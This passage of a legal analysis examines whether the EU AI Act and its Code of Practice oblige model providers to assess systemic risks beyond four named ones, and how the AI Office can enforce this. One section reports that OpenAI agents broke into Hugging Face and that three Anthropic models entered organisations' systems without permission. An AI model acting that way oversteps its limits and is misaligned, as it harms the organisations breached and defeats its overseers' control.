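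Even a standard could not narrow the legal duty, because the presumption of compliance applies only "to the extent that those standards cover those obligations". If a future standard covered only the four named risks, a provider that followed it would be presumed to comply on those four, but would have to show in some other way that it complied on any other systemic risk. A code gives no presumption at all, so it can hardly narrow the duty either.

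Signatories will probably depend on the Code for some time. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) describes it as a way to make compliance easier while external bodies develop the technical standards. The July 2026 amendments instruct the Commission to request further standardisation work "without undue delay", but in the text published by the Council of the EU (2026) this instruction concerns the requirements for high-risk AI systems and does not mention the duties on general-purpose models.

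Article 55(2) requires a provider that does not adhere to an "approved" code to show other adequate means of compliance, and Article 56(6) uses "approve" only for a formal act that the Commission may adopt. On a literal reading, the Code may not yet be approved, in which case its signatories would have to show alternative means, just like Meta. The Commission does not apply the Act this way, and the literal reading would leave little purpose for the first sentence of Article 55(2), which lets providers rely on codes and does not mention approval.

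### The Code's own limits

Objective A in the European Commission's copy of the Safety and Security Chapter describes the Code as a guiding document for demonstrating compliance, but states that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". A signatory can therefore carry out every measure in the chapter and still breach Article 55.

Under the glossary, any term in the chapter that Article 3 of the Act defines has the Act's definition, which "shall prevail in the event of any alternative and/or competing interpretation". Article 3(65) defines systemic risk, so a company could not argue that the phrase "specified systemic risks" in Appendix 1.4 gives the term a narrower meaning for signatories.

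The wording of the commitments supports the same conclusion. In Commitment 2, signatories promise to identify "the systemic risks stemming from the model", without referring to the list of four. Under the preamble, every commitment and measure must be interpreted in light of the objective of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. Reading the Code to let a signatory knowingly ignore a systemic risk would defeat that objective.

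These statements are part of a voluntary document, and they would not stop the Commission from giving the Code more weight than its drafters claimed. They matter legally mainly because they show what a signatory could reasonably expect when it signed.

The Commission promised signatories a "reduced administrative burden" and more legal certainty than other methods of compliance would give them, IAPP reported. The law firm Crowell & Moring advised its clients in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* that the Code does not provide legal certainty, because adherence is voluntary and isn't conclusive evidence of compliance. These positions are compatible, because a signatory knows that the Commission accepts its method but can't be sure that the Commission will accept its conclusions. A company that uses its own method can't be sure of either.

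### What the Commission added in 2025

On 1 August 2025 the Commission published an opinion confirming that the Code meets the requirements of Articles 53 and 55, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*. The Board assessed the Code separately and also found it adequate.

The opinion matters because Article 56(6) requires the AI Office and the Board to assess whether a code covers "the obligations provided for in Articles 53 and 55". A provider could argue that the Commission, in its opinion, has declared the Code's treatment of systemic risk complete.

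That is correct only for the Code as a whole. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* summarises the decision, and a companion entry on the same opinion describes the appendices on systemic risk identification as part of what the Commission had before it. Under Measure 2.1, identification consists of the four named risks and the search for others. The Commission has never found the four adequate alone, and would have had trouble doing so, since it had named risks to fundamental rights as systemic risks a few weeks earlier. So the finding of adequacy probably depends on the search.

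The opinion is also provisional. Digital Policy Alert notes that the Code remains subject to monitoring, evaluation and possible adaptation. Article 56(6) requires this continuing review, so a code that was adequate in 2025 could lose that status if it were not updated as models changed.

The Commission's July 2025 guidelines deal mainly with a different subject and do not list the harms that count as systemic. Skadden's *EU's General-Purpose AI Obligations Are Now in Force, With New Guidance* (2025) introduces them with the question of which providers the obligations apply to. The guidelines also describe how the Commission intends to treat signatories, which affects what a provider gains by following the Code. If a provider adheres to a code with a positive assessment, the Commission will focus its enforcement on whether the provider follows that code. A provider that does not adhere has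 to explain how it complies, for example by comparing its measures with those in the Code, and can expect more requests for information.

Signing the Code gives a company an advantage, because most disputes will be about whether it followed a known procedure and few will be about the meaning of Article 3(65). However, the Code's procedure includes a search for risks beyond the four it names, so the Commission can check that search under the Code itself.

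### What formal approval would change

The Act provides for a stronger form of endorsement. Under Article 56(6) of the 2024 text (reproduced in SpringLex, 2024), the Commission may approve a code through an implementing act and "give it a general validity within the Union". A committee of member state representatives must first vote on the draft. The opinion of August 2025 is not an implementing act, and the Commission does not appear to have adopted one for the Code since.

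Lawmakers did not explain what "general validity" means. It could mean that every provider, including Meta, would have to follow the Code, or only that providers may rely on it throughout the EU. The General Data Protection Regulation supports the weaker meaning, because it uses almost the same phrase for codes of conduct on personal data, and companies still choose whether to join those codes. But a code under the AI Act already operates at EU level, and the Commission alone supervises providers of general-purpose models, so approval in the weaker sense would change very little.

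If approval did bind everyone, it would extend both the Code's minimum of four risks and its search for other risks to all providers of models with systemic risk. Companies that now have to work out their duties from Article 55 would have more to do, and no company would have less to do.

The Commission's approval of the Code could not limit providers' legal duty to the four named risks. The Commission would approve the Code through an implementing act, which can add detail to a law to help apply it uniformly but cannot amend it. If the Commission approved the Code on the understanding that providers could disregard all other systemic risks, the Court of Justice could annul the implementing act. Under the Code's own terms, the AI Act's definition also prevails over the Code's wording.

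The positive assessment also means that, for now, the Commission has no grounds under *Article 56* to set its own common rules. Those rules would have bound all providers and could have specified how to compare an advanced model with weaker ones, which the Code does not do.

### Whether the Commission could bind itself

The Code cannot change the Act, but the Commission's endorsement of the Code could limit how the Commission applies the Act. EU law gives some effect to non-binding official statements, known as soft law.

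In *Grimaldi* (C-322/88, 1989), the Court of Justice held that a worker could not derive enforceable rights from a Commission recommendation on occupational diseases, but that national courts had to take the recommendation into consideration, particularly where it helped to clarify binding rules. By analogy, a court interpreting Article 55 could use the Commission's opinion and guidelines as an aid but would not have to follow them, since the EU treaties provide that opinions have no binding force.

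The 2005 judgment in *Dansk Rørindustri* (C-189/02 P and others) is more useful to a provider. Members of a cartel in district heating pipes challenged fines that the Commission had calculated using its own published guidelines. The Court held that an institution that publishes rules of conduct limits its own discretion, and that departing from those rules in an individual case may breach general principles of law such as equal treatment and the protection of legitimate expectations.

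A signatory could build a defence from this if the Commission fined it for failing to assess discrimination but had accepted similar reports from other companies. Suppose the signatory had followed every measure in the Code and concluded that its model posed only the four named risks. It had relied on the Commission's opinion that the Code adequately covers Article 55, and on guidelines in which the Commission promised to concentrate on adherence to the Code. The signatory would argue that the Commission had broken its own published rules and treated like cases differently.

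EU courts accept this defence if an authority has created the expectation through precise, unconditional and consistent assurances. The Commission's opinion concerns a Code whose first objective states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, and the Commission has reserved the right to review the Code. It has never told providers that addressing the four risks is enough. A careful company would therefore find it hard to claim that it expected immunity.

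The principle of equal treatment adds little to a company's case. If the AI Office approved several Model Reports that covered only the four risks, a company could cite them, but it cannot demand an unlawful advantage because another company received one. The AI Office's silence on such reports would be even weaker evidence, since it may not have examined them closely.

Soft law also ranks below a regulation. The Court held in *Krücken* (316/86) in 1988 that nobody can rely on legitimate expectations against an unambiguous provision of EU law. Only lawmakers can change the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65). According to the Council of the EU's text, the July 2026 amendments to Article 3 changed the definition of a safety component and added definitions of smaller companies, but left the definition of systemic risk unchanged.

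The rule in *Krücken* does not settle every case, however, because Article 3(65) is ambiguous. Lawyers can reasonably disagree about what "specific to" and "significant" mean. Where a provision allows several readings, the Commission can adopt one in its guidelines without contradicting the Act, and a company that follows that reading has a much better claim to protection. For example, if the Commission published a method for comparing models and a signatory used it correctly, a fine based on a different method would be vulnerable in court.

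Such protection would mainly concern past conduct. The pipe manufacturers in *Dansk Rørindustri* lost their appeals, partly because a company cannot expect an authority to keep its policy unchanged. The Commission could announce a broader reading of systemic risk and apply it from then on. The Court of Justice could also reject the Commission's reading.

### Three providers that assess the same four risks

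Suppose three companies each sell a model that employers use to sort job applications. All three have assessed CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation, and none has found any other systemic risk. After release, outside researchers report that all three models are significantly more biased against applicants with foreign names than weaker models are. On the level reading, which compares advanced models with weaker ones, this finding is good evidence that large-scale discrimination is a systemic risk of each model.

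The signatory that carried out the search listed discrimination as a candidate risk, compared its model with two weaker ones, found no significant difference and recorded its reasons. It has followed the Code, so it can use the Code to demonstrate compliance. Its position under Article 55 is also good, because it assessed a "possible" systemic risk, even if it stopped early. The Code does not require a full evaluation of every candidate, and the preamble calls for scrutiny in proportion to the risk.

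The outcome then depends on why the company's result differed from the researchers'. If the company used a reputable test that happened to miss the bias, the Commission would struggle to show negligence, which is a condition for a fine. The argument from legitimate expectations is also strongest here, because the company did what the Commission had called adequate. If the company deliberately chose an unusually biased older model for the comparison, it would have broken Commitment 2 and the rule of good faith, and could not rely on the Code.

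The company's good position does not last indefinitely, because Commitment 2 applies again at the next full assessment and the researchers' findings are new information about the model. If the company then ignored the findings, it could no longer claim that it had searched properly. It would also struggle to argue that data protection law prevented it from testing. A provision added to the Act in July 2026 allows providers of AI models to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct certain biases and they apply safeguards. The provision does not oblige anyone to look for bias, so any obligation must still come from Article 55 or the Code.

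A signatory that assessed the four named risks but skipped the search for others, treating the open route in Measure 2.1 as optional, has broken the Code, whether or not discrimination turns out to be systemic. The breach should be visible because the Model Report has to describe how the company searched for risks among the five types. The company must also assess its adherence to its own Framework at least every 12 months after release and record any departure, with reasons.

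Breaking the Code is not automatically a breach of the Act. The company could try to show that it complied with Article 55 in some other way, for example by pointing to bias tests that a separate team ran under a general ethics policy. Without such work, it has no evidence to counter the researchers' findings. It cannot rely on the Commission's opinion either, because the Commission assessed a code with two routes and the company followed only one.

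The case would be harder if the researchers had found no additional bias. The company could then argue that it had missed no systemic risk and so had not breached Article 55. The Commission could reply that the duty covers "possible" systemic risks, and that a provider which never looks cannot know whether any exist. That reply is persuasive for a harm as well known as biased hiring, but weaker for a remote harm that no reasonable search would have found. "Possible" can also be read more narrowly, to mean a recognised systemic risk that may or may not materialise, and no court has yet chosen between the two readings.

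xAI's published framework, under which the company "may" assess other risks, would put it in this position only if it did not carry out the search in practice. Its confidential Model Reports may describe one.

A company that did not sign the Code cannot have broken it, but the AI Act still applies to the company if it places general-purpose models on the Union market. Article 2, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers such providers wherever they are established.

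The four named risks have no special legal status for a company that has not signed the Code. Such a company could leave out harmful manipulation if it could show that its model was no better at manipulation than weaker models, whereas a signatory has to assess it regardless. But a non-signatory that assesses only the four risks needs an independent explanation of why Article 3(65) covers those harms and no others. The comparison with the Code that the Commission suggests to non-signatories would immediately show that the company had skipped the search for other risks that accompanies the Code's list.

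After the researchers' report, the non-signatory and the signatory that skipped the search are in much the same position under Article 55, because both failed to assess a harm that probably meets the definition of systemic risk. But the Commission would find it easier to act against the signatory, since it could start from the company's broken commitment and defective Model Report. Against the non-signatory, it would have to argue directly from the Act that discrimination is specific to high-impact capabilities and has a significant impact on the Union market. If the non-signatory appealed, the EU courts would have to interpret those conditions without the Code's list to rely on.

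## What is left to the AI Office

If a provider leaves discrimination out of its assessment, it faces no consequences under the AI Act until somebody notices and the AI Office decides to act. The Office's options range from publishing a study to fining the company. The table shows what triggers each option and how far the Commission appears to have used it by early December 2026, four months after its enforcement powers took effect.

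| Means | Trigger | Use so far | Use for an unlisted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information that signatories must consider | The AI Office or the Scientific Panel sends or publishes it | General statements | A press release that mentions fundamental rights |
| Guidance | The AI Office's own decision | On which models the rules cover | None |
| Signatory Taskforce | A meeting with the AI Office | Four meetings by July 2026 | None known |
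| Alert from the Scientific Panel (Article 90) | The panel suspects a concrete risk at Union level | None announced | None |
| Request for information (Article 91) | The Commission's own decision, or a reasoned request from the panel | Since August 2026 | No known question |
| Evaluation of a model (Article 92) | Insufficient information, or a systemic risk to investigate | None announced | None |
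| Order (Article 93) | Usually an evaluation that raises serious concern | None announced | None |
| Fine (Article 101) | An intentional or negligent breach | None announced | None |
| Revision of the Code | A review by the AI Office | None | None |

### Information, guidance and the Signatory Taskforce

When signatories search for risks beyond the four, they must consider relevant information from the AI Office, which could include a study of how current models rank job applicants. The AI Office does not appear to have published such a study on any harm outside the four.

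Guidance on how to compare an advanced model with weaker ones would help more, but the AI Office has recently worked on requirements for outside evaluators. On 15 July 2026 it presented a proposed scoring system for them to experts from 19 organisations, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Evaluators would earn points for relevant expertise and for financial and managerial independence from the provider. The workshop report, published in October, gives the AI Office's current views, which it may change.

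The same month, the European Commission published a study of the Code's Measure 8.1 that includes a detailed checklist for allocating responsibility inside a company. Like the scoring system, the checklist is of little use for a risk that the company has already rejected.

The AI Office and the signatories discuss how to apply the Code in the Signatory Taskforce. At its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the AI Office explained how companies can use data on how people use a model to monitor it after release and to assess systemic risk, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. Such data can reveal harms that nobody thought to test for. A company might learn, for example, that many people use its general chatbot as a therapist. But a company that has rejected harm to mental health as a systemic risk could hold this data without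 ever examining it for that harm.

Participants in the same meeting discussed "marginal-risk" clauses. Under such a clause in its Framework, a company may consider advancing its models' capabilities because a competitor has deployed a potentially unsafe system. The AI Office insisted that companies use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

This limits the argument that a risk is tolerable because others already create it, but only for risks that a company has identified as systemic. A company can reject an unlisted risk because weaker models cause the same harm, even without exceptional circumstances. The Taskforce could have discussed this in a later session on risk identification, but it does not appear to have held one.

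### The press release of 30 July 2026

The Commission's clearest public statement about unlisted risks is one sentence in a press release, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026, IP/26/1714), which it issued three days before enforcement began. The sentence states that providers of the most advanced models have additional obligations to address risks of large-scale harm, "such as" the four named risks and "threats to fundamental rights". The Commission kept the sentence when it posted the text on its Futurium platform just after enforcement began. Help Net Security's report at the time used "including" instead of "such as", but both introduce examples.

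A press release cannot amend the Act or add a fifth risk to the Code's list. The sentence also does not imply that every threat to fundamental rights is systemic, because it concerns only "large-scale harm" from the most advanced models. The wording is loose too, since the next sentence presents risks to European cybersecurity and AI acting outside human control as if they were additional, although cyber offence and loss of control are already among the examples. The Commission plainly wrote the passage for a general audience, and a court would give little weight to its exact phrasing.

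The release still has some legal use. The additional obligations are those of Article 55, so the Commission has publicly taken the position that the statutory duty can extend to fundamental rights. The release arguably also counts as information from the AI Office that signatories must take into account. However, it contains almost no information about a risk, since it identifies no model, particular harm or evidence.

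### Alerts from the Scientific Panel

Article 90 lets the Scientific Panel, whose members work for neither the provider nor the Commission, send the AI Office a "qualified alert". The panel may do so if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level or belongs in the systemic-risk class.

To issue an alert, the panel needs reasons to suspect a risk but does not have to prove it, and the risk does not have to be one of the Code's four. An alert would therefore suit a harm such as biased hiring, which a provider may have examined only briefly. The Commission may then use its powers to investigate, after informing the member states' representatives on the Board, but it is not obliged to.

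The Commission appointed the 60 experts in June 2026 to serve in a personal capacity. They held a first meeting in the summer, a special meeting with Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen on 9 October, and a second regular meeting on 23 November. There they discussed the scope of their initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, "harmful manipulation and socio-technical risks", CBRN risks and loss of control. The Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* mentions no alert.

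The Commission did not define socio-technical risks, but the term usually refers to harms that arise from how people and institutions use a technology, such as biased hiring. The Commission's use of the term is the only sign so far that the panel may work on harms outside the four named risks. The AI Office also invited the experts to propose their own topics, so a member could raise discrimination or privacy without waiting for the Commission to do so.

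### The first requests for information

Under Article 91, the Commission may request the documents that providers must keep under Articles 53 and 55, and anything else needed to check compliance. It does not have to suspect a breach first. This makes Article 91 the most practical way to find out about a rejected risk, which a Model Report might not mention.

The Commission first used this power on 24 August 2026. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers and saw the process from their side, gives this date, as does Wright's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Mondaq's date of 29 August cannot be right, because Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) had already reported on 26 August that the requests were out. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA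 de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, based on an interview with Virkkunen, also placed them in that week. The later date probably comes from a LinkedIn post about the requests that Virkkunen published the following weekend.

Lawyers also disagree about whether the companies had to answer. Mondaq describes requests for information as legally binding, whereas Mätzler reports that these were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that a company may decline to answer a simple request but can be fined for giving the AI Office a misleading answer. However, that rule applies to AI systems that the AI Office supervises, such as a chatbot built by the maker of the underlying model.

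Article 91 requires model providers to supply the requested information, and Article 101 allows a fine if they don't. In *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, Pisonero Hernández also quotes Virkkunen as saying in advance that requests for information "will become mandatory" from August 2026. The reported questions all concerned models, so the companies had to answer. "Simple" probably means only that the AI Office sent a letter and the Commission did not adopt a formal decision.

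More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. The Commission has not named them, but Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The requests covered two subjects:

- **Safety and security.** These questions concerned the protection of models against physical, human and AI-related threats, independent external evaluation, and monitoring after release.
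- **Training data and copyright.** These questions went to companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training content and had not taken part in the earlier informal dialogues. The companies had to provide the summary and explain how they comply with EU copyright rules.

Mondaq counts more than 30 companies in the copyright group alone, while Borak gives that figure as the total for all the requests. Either way, most recipients were probably asked mainly about copyright. Mätzler says that providers of models with systemic risk were also asked about Article 55.

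None of the published descriptions mentions a question about risks outside the four, but the Commission has not released the letters, so they may contain one. Even if they don't, officials may learn something from the answers. A company that describes its external evaluations has to explain what the evaluators tested for, and an official could notice that nobody tested for bias, though that is different from asking the company which risks it rejected and why.

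### What has followed

The AI Office has since focused more on one of the named risks. The requests for information came after a summer in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had entered the computer systems of three organisations without permission. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that on 1 September a Commission spokesman said the Commission was in close contact with both companies. Two weeks later, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), a spokesman said it was high time for providers to get their most advanced models under control.

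In the autumn, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about these loss-of-control incidents. The Scientific Panel contributed questions, its first known contribution to enforcement. The AI Office asked about every time a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed in their risk assessments and security practices. The requests show that regulators can react quickly when a harm is visible and already among the Code's named risks. Nobody has publicly reported a comparable request about discrimination, privacy or mental health.

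### How a rejected risk could come to the AI Office's attention

The AI Office needs a reason to ask about a harm that no company has reported. Since the summer it has had three channels for outside information, which differ in who can complain and about what.

Any person or organisation can use the Complaint Tool, but only to report alleged breaches by providers of AI *systems* that the AI Office supervises. A job applicant rejected by a biased hiring tool could use the Complaint Tool only if the AI Office supervised the hiring tool, for example because the same company had built both the tool and the underlying model. If the hiring tool's developer had used another company's model, the applicant would have to turn to a national authority, which does not supervise the model.

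A firm that builds on a model has a better route. Article 89(2) gives it the right to complain that the model's provider has breached the Act, and Mondaq lists failure to mitigate systemic risk among the possible grounds. The firm can see bias in its own product, but it may hesitate to accuse a supplier it depends on.

The Whistleblower Tool is potentially the most useful channel for unlisted risks. It is open to people who work with model providers, and the AI Office promises confidentiality. An employee may know that the company listed harm to teenagers as a possible risk, saw worrying test results, and then rejected the risk with a one-line reason. Nobody outside the company could learn this from a Model Report that describes only the search for risks.

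### Testing a model

After consulting the Board, the AI Office may evaluate a model itself under Article 92 to judge whether the provider complies, if the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks at Union level, in particular after an alert from the panel. In either case, the risk does not have to be on the Code's list.

The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, lets the Commission demand access to a provider's model through the ordinary programming interface, as well as access to the source code, the model's weights and the infrastructure that hosts it. The Commission can demand every level of access that the provider's own staff have. It can also require the provider to switch off logging of what the Commission does with the model, where this is necessary to protect the evaluation.

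These powers would help a lot with bias. Outside researchers can test a released model, but only after the company has trained it to avoid openly prejudiced answers. With internal access, evaluators might also be able to test a version from before that training, if the company has kept one. If logging were off, the company could not tell which harm the evaluators were looking for, so it could not prepare an explanation in advance.

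The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the evaluation. It normally selects them through a public call, but it can appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly, so an expert who warned of a harm could later test for it. To judge an expert's independence, the Commission looks at the expert's contracts with any provider during at least the previous 12 months. The provider can object to an expert, giving reasons.

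No evaluation under Article 92 has been announced, and according to etailment the Commission is still building its own secure environments for testing the most advanced models. Comparing how a model and an older one treat job applicants takes much less equipment than testing whether a model can escape from a network, so a lack of facilities would be a poor reason to leave bias until last.

### Orders and binding commitments

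Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to reduce a risk if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at Union level. It can also require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The evaluation condition is hard to meet for an unlisted risk. The AI Office would first have to test the model and then have grounds to believe that the harm meets the Act's definition. The Commission could cite the Code's list and the company's own risk tiers for cyber offence, but for discrimination it would have to make the whole argument itself, including the comparison with weaker models.

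Article 93 also allows a settlement, which may be the more likely outcome. The AI Office can hold a structured dialogue with the provider before ordering anything. If the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. A company might agree to retrain a model that disadvantages applicants with foreign names, and to publish bias tests for its next models, while still denying that the law required it to. This would avoid litigation over what "specific to" means, but other companies would learn little about their own duties.

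The implementing act allows the Commission to reopen a closed case if the provider breaks its commitments or gave incomplete or misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly. The Commission could therefore reconsider a risk that did not seem systemic at first if the provider later gained a large new group of users.

The implementing act also lets the Commission impose interim measures in emergencies, even before it opens formal proceedings. The Commission needs evidence that appears to show a breach of the Act, and an urgent reason such as imminent serious harm to health. A chatbot that encouraged suicidal users could meet this test if its provider had also neglected a duty under the Act. Biased hiring would be less likely to meet it, because the harm happens slowly.

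### Fines

Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentional or negligent breaches. The Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. Penalties have a five-year limitation period, which gives the Commission more time to act on harms that take years to become visible.

To fine a provider for neglecting an unlisted risk, the Commission would have to prove that the risk is systemic and that the provider was at least negligent in missing it. A provider with a reasonable legal argument that the risk was not systemic would have a fair defence against negligence, at least until the Commission published its own view.

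The Commission can more easily fine a company for how it deals with the AI Office. Article 101 also covers a provider that ignores a request for information, gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, refuses access for an evaluation, or disobeys an order. If the AI Office asked how a signatory compared its model's bias with that of weaker models, and the company described a comparison it never made, the Commission could fine it for the false answer without deciding whether discrimination is a systemic risk. A specific question about rejected risks would therefore put real pressure on a company to have done the search for risks.

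### Staff and priorities

The AI Office probably cannot pursue every harm at once. In July a Commission official told Soares that the office had 145 staff in six teams, with 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. The Commission has proposed 38 more staff for enforcement, subject to the 2027 EU budget. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which Pour Demain found the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

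Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups that want strict enforcement and urged the Commission to use its powers early, suggested concentrating on the few companies with the most capable models. She mentioned cyber risks as a possible starting point and warned against neglecting biological risks and loss of control. All three fall under the four named risks. This is a sensible use of a small staff, but they would have to deal with unlisted risks in whatever time remains.

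Politics may have the same effect. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under the Digital Markets Act in July, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies. If the Commission expects that reaction, it has good reason to begin with a case it is almost sure to win. A fine for discrimination would be less certain, because it would depend on an untested reading of Article 3(65).

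### Revising the Code

The AI Office could avoid much of this argument by changing the list. Under Article 56, its role includes encouraging and facilitating the review and adaptation of codes of practice, particularly as technical standards emerge. A revised Appendix 1.4 could name discrimination as a risk again, as the first two drafts did, and signatories would then have to assess it without first deciding whether it meets the Act's definition. A smaller revision could require every Model Report to list the risks a company considered and rejected, with its reasons, which the AI Office could then question.

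No revision of the list has been announced. New evidence that bias grows with capability would weaken one of the chairs' reasons for dropping discrimination from the list. A revision would still bind only companies that accept it, and a signatory that objected to a fifth named risk could presumably withdraw from the chapter.
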